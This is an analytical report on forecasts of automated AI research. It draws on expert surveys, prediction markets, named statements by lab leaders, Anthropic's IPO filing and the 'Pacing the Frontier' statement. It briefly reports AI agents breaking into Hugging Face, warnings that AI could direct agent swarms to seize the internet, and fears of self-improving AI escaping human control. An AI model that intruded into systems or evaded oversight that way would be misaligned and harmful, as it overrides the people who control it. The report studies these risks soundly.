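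Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the fourth round, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at any of five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the analysts removed people invited by mistake. AI Impacts asked them for the year in which "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would become as likely as not. The date was 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round.

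Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences used to build the sample. A scientist whose employer keeps her results secret won't be on the invitation list, and neither will most engineers who run large training jobs. Some lab staff will be on it because of papers they wrote before they were hired. For example, a student who published in 2023 and joined a lab in 2024 could have been invited. This tilts the lab respondents towards recent arrivals. Comparing industry with academia in such a sample would therefore tell us about the part of industry that publishes, most of which isn't at a frontier lab.

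The wording of a question may affect forecasts more than where the respondents work. AI Impacts' respondents gave a date of 2042 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when it would be possible to automate every occupation. In 2023, the date for automating every occupation was 2116, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. One would expect the dates for tasks and occupations to be close together, since machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. AI Impacts' researchers don't fully understand the gap.

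The 2023 survey also asked about an intelligence explosion. Some respondents judged an argument about whether progress would speed up dramatically within five years if AI did nearly all research and development. As in Forethought's interviews, they could answer without saying when, or whether, they expected AI to do the research.

A smaller, more recent poll came closer to measuring timing. From 1 to 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 26% thought AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, and another 21% expected it within two years. The poll defined such AI loosely, as a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue with little human intervention. Many of those who said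 it already existed may have been thinking of coding agents that people still direct. Another 35% expected it in three to 25 years, a range far too wide for our purposes because it groups people who expect self-improving AI in 2030 with people who expect it in 2050.

Some groups outside frontier labs also expect much earlier dates than published researchers do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a forecasting survey in which 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. The respondents' median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2030, about twelve years earlier than the published researchers' median, under a definition almost identical to the one AI Impacts used. These respondents had chosen to spend time forecasting AI. The same kind of self-selection could explain a similar gap between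 lab staff and academics, such as the one Field and colleagues found in interviews.

### The chance of a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and FRI published a pilot study of what would follow if AI became good at AI research. They surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. Five of the eight experts had a graduate degree in a relevant subject or had done machine-learning research, and all eight had some experience forecasting AI. METR warns that they don't represent AI experts in general.

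METR and FRI's main question was about "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a model is trained with twice the computing power and algorithms that are twice as efficient, effective compute increases fourfold. METR and FRI asked for the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

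This is a demanding condition because growth compounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year over those six years (a round number for illustration), it would have grown a millionfold in total. Matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year. The two-year period would also have to begin by the start of 2027 to end before 2029.

The experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. METR and FRI then asked both groups to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. When asked to suppose instead that a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained very sceptical.

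These eight people seem to have seen a large gap between AI beating researchers on month-long projects and AI replacing them. That fits the distinction between doing a researcher's tasks and doing the whole job. But the median of eight answers lies halfway between the fourth and the fifth, so one or two people could have produced much of the difference. METR calls the results only suggestive.

The participants disagreed much more about what acceleration would do to the world. The experts gave median probabilities above 18% to each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap did not close even when they supposed that progress had already sped up threefold or tenfold. Two people can therefore agree about automated research and still seem to disagree completely, because one is thinking about the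 pace of research and the other about its effects on the world.

METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. This makes the experts' 20% seem more plausible, but it doesn't settle the main question because it concerns one company and a different baseline.

### Why a community forecast isn't an insider signal

Anyone can submit forecasts to Metaculus, which combines them into a community median. Manifold runs prediction markets with play money, while Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. A typical contract pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests that traders put the chance at around 40%.

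Some lab employees surely use these sites. But a user name doesn't reveal an employer, and a profile that mentions a job at OpenAI is no better proof than a claim in an anonymous poll. Even if we knew who worked where, a community median would obscure their views. Suppose 1,000 people forecast the arrival of AGI and 20 of them work at labs. If all 20 saw something alarming at work and switched from late to early dates, the median would move only to the old 48th percentile, a change of perhaps a few months.

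Metaculus forecasts may also influence lab staff, as Sala suspected at Conjecture. If lab staff anchor on the Metaculus date and Metaculus users follow what lab leaders say in public, the two groups could agree closely without either having independent evidence.

A market price can respond much more to one well-informed person, if that person has enough money. But outsiders who see the price move can't tell whether the buyer was someone at a lab, a rich enthusiast or a computer program. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of a forecasting start-up claimed that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus tournament that summer. The blog's author works with a company that builds such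 agents, and notes that the tournaments aren't strict tests of AI against people. Still, unusual accuracy on these sites is no longer much reason to suspect an insider.

Prices for distant events can also understate traders' probabilities, because traders could earn a return on their money elsewhere. A contract might pay a dollar in six years if an automated AI researcher exists by then. A trader who puts the chance at 50% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay only about 40 cents, unless the platform pays interest. Reading that price as a probability would understate the trader's estimate by about ten percentage points. Some traders may pay even less, because they expect money to matter less in a world where AI does most of the work.

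The contract also needs terms that someone outside the company can check. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an "automated coder" in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) as AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The idea is clear, but no company is likely to face that choice, so a market operator would have to guess what the company would do.

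### Release dates, benchmark scores and research automation

Lab staff know some things that would be worth money on a prediction market. Suppose an employee knows that her company will release a model next week, while the market price implies a 40% chance of a release this month. She can pay 40 cents for a contract that will almost certainly be worth a dollar within days.

Her job gives her much less of an advantage in predicting whether an automated AI researcher will exist by 2030. She may know how well an unreleased model does research today, but nobody at her company has used the models of 2029. If what she has seen raises her estimate from 40% to 45%, her expected gain is five cents, and she has to wait years for it. Well-timed trades on release dates would be evidence that someone had seen a launch schedule, but not of what that person expected from AI in five years, since a colleague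 who thinks AI will never automate research could have profited equally from the same schedule.

Inside knowledge can help somewhat with forecasts of benchmark scores. When LEAP members were predicting the longest time horizon of 2026, a member who worked at Anthropic could have known more than the others about how Mythos Preview performed on long tasks. That would have helped with the forecast for December, but been of little use for the question about AGI, where the median forecast was 24 years away.

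A public bet by a named employee could be better evidence, as long as the terms define the milestone and the date. The odds also matter. Someone who risks $1,000 to win $3,000 if an automated AI researcher exists by 2030 apparently thinks the chance is above 25%, but may still think it probably won't happen.

An employee's bet on AI progress may not reflect her beliefs. If her savings are mostly in company shares, she could sensibly bet on slow progress as insurance, because the bet would pay out if her shares did badly. She also has little reason to bet on fast progress, since she already stands to gain from it through her shares. And if her employer forbids staff to bet on AI, we can't infer anything about their expectations from their not betting.

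## Named forecasts by current and former lab staff

We know where lab staff who forecast under their own names work, but they are mostly founders, chief executives and chief scientists, and they seldom say how likely they think a date is. Among the current staff in this table, only Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives probabilities. The rows run roughly from easier to harder research milestones, and the last three are about AI in general.

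| Milestone | Who, and role at the time | When | Date or probability | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress | Anthropic | November 2026 | Threshold met, judging by expected future models | Company determination in a securities filing |
| AI completes research projects lasting months | Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), Jack Clark and Anton Korinek (Anthropic), with 19 others | September 2026 | Mid-2028 | Tentative extrapolation in a joint paper |
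| Automated AI researcher | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | 2025 | "A few years away" | Personal forecast |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | September 2026 | March 2028 | Company target |
| AI researchers that outdo the best human team | Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI employee | November 2026 | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Personal forecast, shared with co-authors |
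| AI builds its successor with no human involved | Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder | May 2026 | About 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | Personal forecast |
| "Powerful AI" | Anthropic | 2025 | Early 2027 | Company forecast |
| AGI | Andrej Karpathy, former OpenAI researcher | Undated interview | About a decade away | Personal forecast |
| AI able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | September 2026 | Within six to twelve months | Warning |

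### Targets, company forecasts and warnings

OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target. Its managers might privately put the chance of success by then at 30% or at 80%, and the target would make sense either way, so the date can't be treated as their median forecast.

OpenAI also hasn't committed to taking people out of the process. In its November update on research acceleration, OpenAI writes that humans are still central to AI development and that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

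Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, write that frontier companies expect AI R&D to run without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation "between 2027 and 2028". On their definition, AI must have the authority to run the research as well as the ability. But on 2 November Anthropic told investors that it didn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely in this way, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. A company could still do something it considers unsafe, especially if it feared losing to a rival, but a target for building an automated researcher doesn't show that the company expects to hand over control.

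Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will be the first that can be tested. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines the term as, among other things, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Such a system could presumably do a researcher's job. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all, but argues that it is unlikely to come true. The post also criticizes the prediction as imprecise and Anthropic for making no intermediate ones. Without those, outsiders couldn't easily tell along the way whether the forecast was on track.

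Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could gain the ability to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet, according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. This warning is about danger rather than research ability, and a system might be able to do this while being a mediocre researcher. Saying that AI "could" gain this ability also doesn't imply that he thinks it likely, since even a 5% chance of losing the internet would be well worth a warning.

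### Clark's median date

Clark put the probability of an AI successor being built with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. The Decoder reported these figures in May 2026, in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*

"By 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year. If he meant the end, his probability rises from 30% to 60% during 2028. A steady rise would pass 50% at the end of August. Assuming instead a constant monthly chance of it happening, given that it hasn't happened yet, puts the median in early August. If he meant the start of 2027, the same two methods put the median in the spring of 2028.

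He also leaves 40% for later years or never.

His 30% chance covers the roughly 20 months from May 2026 to the end of 2027. If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, his figures imply a 43% chance (30 out of the remaining 70) that it arrives in 2028, so the chance per month more than doubles.

Clark sounds less definite in the documents he has co-written. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June essay, calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable", and its timeline gives "20XX?" as the date for the stage at which AI agents build and train models. He may not have changed his mind since May, because his forecast then left a 40% chance of "later or never". But readers couldn't tell from the essay whether his probability for 2028 was 5% or 60%.

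### Kokotajlo's revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project. He has published enough forecasts since then to show how his expectations have changed.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, looking back to summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | Median 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
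| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The milestone changes twice, so the six dates don't form one series. His forecast moved a year later in the first pair, about a year and a half earlier in the second, and earlier again in the third.

Kokotajlo first changed his forecast while he and his co-authors were writing *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, they kept the scenario's date because he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. A forecaster's most likely year can come before their median if they give some weight to much later dates. Readers who took the title as the team's median were too early, since Kokotajlo's median was about a year later and most of his co-authors'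 medians were later than his.

*AI Futures Model* (2025) then reported a larger shift. AI Futures Project's median forecast for full coding automation moved later by roughly three to five years, mainly because the group improved its model of how AI speeds up AI research. New events contributed little to the change.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo was moving his forecast back toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons, including that he now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5 as he had previously estimated. He was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

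If progress is exponential, the faster doubling shortens a four-year wait by about 13 months. Cutting the requirement to a third saves 1.6 doublings, or about six more months. The total is close to the year and a half by which his median moved, although the group's actual forecasting model is more complicated. On this rough estimate, about a third of the revision came from his impression of a single AI model.

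In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reported only slightly shorter timelines. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within a week in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All six authors, including Kokotajlo, now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is harder to achieve than automating one ordinary researcher's job.

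Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7, based on METR's estimates that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the speedup (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of this much acceleration by November at under 4%. They responded mainly by changing their forecast. But METR's estimates may also be wrong, since they are so far from the model's prediction and their range was wide.

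Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Forcing the full model to match the 1.7 figure gives a median of February 2027, and adding an estimate of the acceleration in May makes the date later. They say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the conclusion.

They also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Suppose they see a 25% chance of a slowdown that rules out a superhuman researcher in 2027, and a 60% chance that one arrives that year otherwise (both numbers are invented). The overall chance is then 45%, which is too low to call 2027 likely. The assumption matters more now that Amodei is among those calling for a slowdown, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

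Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI probably had little influence on his latest forecast revision, because the new information came from inside Anthropic and he learned about it from METR's public report.

### The September 2026 paper

Pachocki and Clark work for companies that compete for staff, customers and computing power, but both co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and Anthropic, is also an author. The other 19 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and most work at universities and research organisations.

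They write that, on its current course, AI will take over most, and perhaps all, of the work of AI R&D within a few years. Their "tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will be able to do research projects lasting months by mid-2028, which is the most specific date they give. They add that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously". They give no probabilities for these forecasts in the main text.

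Much of the paper is about what would follow from full automation. Once AI does all the research, better AI means more research labour, but each further advance also becomes harder to find. It compares the two effects using a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates for as long as *r* is above 1 and gradually fades if *r* is below 1. Data from three subfields of AI give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

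According to the paper, progress might well also be hindered by shortages of data and computing power, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can last three months or more. It describes the evidence on computing power as mixed, because nobody outside the companies knows whether useful experiments must get larger as the largest models do. Forethought's interviewees gave much the same reason for expecting a smaller speed-up.

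The paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues has 22 authors and can contain only what all of them accept, so it is a poor guide to what Pachocki or Clark expects. In May Clark gave a 60% chance of a harder milestone being reached by the end of 2028, but in September he signed this paper, which someone with a 10% estimate could also have signed. The paper does show that senior people at two rival labs consider rapid automation plausible enough to warn governments about, though it can't show a distinct insider view because so many outsiders also signed it.

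### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's most closely examined statement about automated research is in the documents for its sale of shares. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions. In the original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

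A bot co-wrote Zinner's account, so a second one is useful. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), a Romanian article that draws on Gizmodo, describes the same change between the two November versions.

The policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic relied on the one about speed, which requires the company to observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

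Four days before the second amendment, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) had drawn the same conclusion from METR's findings. Anthropic relied instead on models it hadn't yet built or finished. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't identify those models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when.

The threshold can also be met by a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is closer to our question. The 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, says that the model does not seem close to this. Anthropic published that assessment within two days of saying that it expected AI to double its pace of progress. METR's assessment had already shown that both statements can be true at once.

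Legal liability makes the filing more trustworthy in some respects than an essay. US securities law lets investors sue a company whose registration statement contains a serious falsehood or omission, usually without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that Securities and Exchange Commission staff may also ask a company to substantiate its claims or say more about risks before the sale, though not every revision comes from such a request.

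These rules work best for facts. Anthropic would take a serious risk by saying it had made a determination when it hadn't, but a much smaller one by making an honest forecast that turned out wrong. The rules also encourage companies to list too many dangers, because a shareholder who loses money can complain about a missing warning but hardly about an unnecessary one. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's is still unusually long. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing.

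The statement of 10 November goes further than an ordinary warning because Anthropic declared that something had happened, and its own policy attaches safety plans to that declaration. But investors might like the news as well as fear it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger called thezvi in earlier sections, interprets the original filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Observer reports that the company would be worth about $1.02 trillion at the top of the price range set on 10 November. Buyers at that price presumably hope that AI research will speed up.

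### Longer dates and doubts about the evidence

Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, gives the longest timeline in the table, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. His forecast is for AGI, which may well arrive later than an automated AI researcher. He evidently still finds it worthwhile to automate parts of research now, since he built the system, described earlier, in which an agent improves a model's training code.

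People often count Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, among the sceptics. In September 2026 he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported, though Meta had just delayed a model over safety and security concerns. His remark is weak evidence about his timeline, because he could think dangerous systems are decades away, or think they are close and trust companies to manage them.

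Hundreds of staff below executive rank signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, but almost none appear in the table. A few joined the argument about METR's findings in November. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, names David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind as two who had doubts. Between them, they objected that METR's public report lacked rigour, partly because of Anthropic's redactions, and that spending on computing power was growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

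80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR had considered and rejected computing power as the explanation. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind METR's 80% estimate, so Holtz and Krier can't check how METR separated the effect of AI from other changes at the company. Their doubts are reasonable on the public evidence, though METR may still be right.

The essay calls the debate about recursive self-improvement "unfocused, extreme, and dramatically oversimplified". It argues that people have long used AI to improve AI, and that the real danger is the narrower one of letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. The author wants laws against that, and concedes that the people most worried about it have been right about a lot so far. The essay reports no dates from the three employees, but we can't infer that they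 have long timelines, because a person can reject METR's estimate and still expect automated researchers in 2029.

### The forecasts grouped by milestone

The forecasts in the table agree much less than the cluster of dates in 2027 and 2028 suggests, because they refer to different milestones. Only Hassabis and OpenAI address the automated AI researcher directly. Hassabis said "a few years" in 2025, which could mean 2027 or 2030, and OpenAI gave a target rather than a forecast.

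Some harder milestones also have earlier dates than easier ones. Kokotajlo expects AI that outdoes the world's best research team in 2027, before OpenAI aims to have a system that can do one researcher's job. Anthropic expects "powerful AI" earlier still. The September paper gives mid-2028 for research projects lasting a few months, which should be easier than any of these. Because the forecasts come from different people, their order suggests real disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

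Clark's forecast is the most useful because it also implies a minimum probability for an easier milestone, the automated AI researcher. An AI that builds its successor with no human involved must be able to do a researcher's whole job. If he gives such an AI at least a 60% chance by the end of 2028, to be consistent he must give an automated researcher at least the same chance. His median for an automated researcher is therefore the second half of 2028 at the latest, and perhaps much earlier. If the probability rises steadily, his forecast implies about a 37% chance of an AI that builds its successor by OpenAI's target date of March 2028.

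We can't make a similar calculation for anyone else now at a lab. The table is consistent with Hassabis, Pachocki and Amodei each putting the chance of an automated AI researcher by the end of 2028 as low as 20% or as high as 90%.

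## The "Pacing the Frontier" statement and its signatories

Far more lab staff signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 than have published forecasts under their own names. But the statement gives no date or probability for automated AI research, and people with very different timelines could sign it honestly.

### The text and its organisers

The statement appeared on 28 July. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, by thezvi, reprints it in full, as does the newsletter of Clark, one of the signatories. It opens by saying that AI could make the future much better but might not. On timelines, it says the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories find it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but see a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control.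 They say society may therefore need to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist yet.

The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, points out that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies. Signatories do seem to have different policies in mind. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wants the option of a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's, and believes most signatories he knows agree. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

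Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording. So at least one of the companies whose beliefs the statement describes helped to word it.

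Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) calls the signatories "verified". The OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote that he had signed with his real name and the organisers had chosen to display his pseudonym, so in at least one case they knew more than they published. Colleagues can spot a false name on a public list, but outsiders have to trust the organisers about the 267 signatories who were anonymous on 28 July. Even if all 267 were impostors, 867 named signatories would remain.

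### What a signature commits a person to

The sentence about automating research describes what the companies believe, so a Google engineer who thinks the companies are wrong could still agree with it. "Could be close" can describe a low probability, and the statement doesn't define "close" or "automating AI research". Someone who expects AI to write all the code by 2027 but never to choose a research direction could sign alongside someone who expects a model to build its successor next year.

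A person can also sign only because they support the policy. An employee who puts just a 5% chance on automated AI research by 2030 might still want governments to prepare, because the effort is small compared with the possible harm.

thezvi, who strongly supports the statement, thinks its breadth was a strength. It let people sign without believing that the time to slow down had come, and without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted much blunter language, complained about the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of recent security failures while signatories would mean AI that could wipe out humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and thought this was deliberate. Vague wording attracts more signatures, but each one then tells us less about what the person expects.

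Some summaries drop the statement's qualifications. The Institute for Progress gives its first claim as frontier companies "are close to fully automating AI R&D", which removes "believe" and "could" and adds "fully". thezvi concludes that many lab employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow. Judging by what some signatories wrote elsewhere, that is probably true of many of them, but the statement doesn't establish it.

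In a later post, thezvi quotes a much more dramatic forecast by the policy writer Samuel Hammond, who expects a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours once AI improves itself. thezvi introduces this as what "the labs actually expect", but someone could sign the statement and still think Hammond's forecast is absurd.

Most signatories probably consider automated AI research a real possibility, since someone who thought it was impossible would have little reason to ask for tools to pace it. They also seem sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a software engineer at Google, writes that he signed because he agrees with the statement and that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He rejects the charge that signatories want to hype their products or keep competitors out through regulation. If he is right, the signatories are worried, but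 their signatures don't show whether they expect automated researchers in 2027 or in 2045.

The statement came out about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One commenter at Meta called the attack an undeniable warning. Some people may therefore have signed because existing AI already seemed hard to control, regardless of what they expected from automated research.

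### How many people signed at each company

The list had 1,134 signatures when akrolsmir copied it on 28 July. A day after the launch, thezvi counted 1,224. Le360 gave 1,273 on 30 July, and Willison gave 1,324 on 2 August.

Anthropic accounted for 47% of the signatures in the 28 July copy. We can infer little about Anthropic's staff from this percentage alone, because a company can supply many signatures by being large or by having employees who are unusually willing to sign. If Anthropic had employed 50,000 people, its 533 signatures would have come from about 1% of them, a lower rate than OpenAI's.

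The table combines the counts from 28 July with LinkedIn headcounts that Andrew Trask collected the same day, as quoted by thezvi. The figure for all of Google is a rough minimum.

| Company | Signatures | Share of all signatures | Employees | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google, compared with Google DeepMind's staff | 191 | 17% | 10,219 | 1.9% |
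| Google, compared with the whole company | 191 | 17% | Over 150,000 | About 0.1% |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign the statement as OpenAI's. Anthropic accounted for about a fifth of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but half of the signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Trask's own rates for Anthropic and OpenAI are slightly higher, at 9.8% and 3.3%. He counted signatures by searching the statement's website for company names, which would also have counted any mentions in the comments. LinkedIn headcounts have errors too, since some people never create a profile and others don't update theirs after leaving. These errors are unlikely to explain the threefold difference between the two companies.

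Google's rate is much less certain. The list usually gives the employer as "Google", and some signatories clearly work outside DeepMind, including a security chief who serves media companies for Google Cloud. Dividing all 191 signatures by DeepMind's headcount overstates the rate there. Dividing by the whole company's headcount understates the rate among people who build AI, since most Google employees do something else. Meta's rate is uncertain for the same reason. Its 62 signatures come to roughly one in a thousand employees, but the signatories include a content producer and an engineer from Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division.

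Not all signatories at Anthropic and OpenAI do research either. They include at least three recruiters and eight people in sales or related roles, as well as a lawyer and a labour economist. We can't calculate what share of researchers signed, because many signatories give no job title and "Member of Technical Staff" can mean a scientist or an engineer. A rough upper limit for Anthropic's technical staff is about 17%, assuming that technical departments made up 56% of the company in July, as The Geek reported for 2026, and that all 533 signatories worked in them.

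Senior people signed at a higher rate. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders are on the list, as are the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on prominent staff. If so, the rates reflect whom the organisers approached as well as who agreed with them.

### What the comments add

By 28 July, 70 signatories had left a public comment. These comments are better evidence of what individuals expect than the statement is, but only six mention a future period.

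| Commenter | Period | What the comment is about |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Tontchev, Meta | 3 to 10 years | When superhuman AI is likely to arrive |
| Anonymous, Anthropic | Two years or four | What people at the companies debate: when AI will be advancing itself beyond human control |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | The next two years | When many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible |
| Dawn Song, Meta | The next few years | When many researchers consider recursive self-improvement plausible |
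| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | The next couple of years | When faster AI R&D could make progress dangerous |
| Mathieu Lariviere, Meta | The next five years | The critical window for reducing AI's risks |

Only Tontchev gives his own forecast of when a milestone will be reached. His range is 2029 to 2036 for superhuman AI, which is a different milestone from an automated AI researcher. Wolfe and Song report what others find plausible, which could mean a probability of 10%.

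The anonymous Anthropic employee makes the strongest claim about what colleagues think. If they are debating only whether self-improving AI will escape human control in two years or four, then nearly all of them expect it to happen by 2030. I would treat this as a description of the people this employee talks to, since some of the lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected much less dramatic change.

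None of the 70 comments gives a numerical probability, but one signatory, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, published some elsewhere. thezvi quotes him as seeing roughly a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse, and a further 30% chance of a future that falls far short of what was possible. Thomas calls these numbers very approximate. They are estimates of how things will turn out and don't cover when he expects AI to automate research.

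No commenter plainly doubts short timelines, though a few express narrower doubts. Hadfield doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. An anonymous Meta employee thinks people have exaggerated the security abilities of frontier models. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, writes that models do more of the work every month, but he isn't sure whether or where this will level off.

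The lack of outright doubters is weak evidence about lab staff as a whole, because the 70 commenters are about 6% of the signatories and were explaining why they signed. By a generous count, only 13 mention AI doing or speeding up AI research. The others write about competition between companies, relations with China, cyberattacks or the need for regulation.

The comments about the writers' own work may be the most useful. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote his own code a year earlier and now writes none. He gives Claude high-level instructions and lets it run the experiments. He expects this trend to continue, "possibly" until AI development involves almost no human input. His comment shows how first-hand experience can make full automation seem plausible, but he doesn't say when it might happen or how likely it is.

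### The people who didn't sign

About 90% of Anthropic's employees and 97% of OpenAI's hadn't signed the statement by the evening of 28 July. Even if every Anthropic signatory expected an automated AI researcher by 2028, we would still know the views of only about one in ten of the company's staff.

The other nine might not have heard of the statement, might avoid petitions, or might support it without signing. Altman's name doesn't appear in the 28 July copy, although his company endorsed the statement and he was telling reporters that AI development needed pacing. Demis Hassabis's name is also missing, although a commenter at Google lists him among the leaders who have publicly supported the ability to slow down. thezvi noticed that nobody from xAI seemed to have signed, which could reflect staff opinion, company culture or who the organisers knew.

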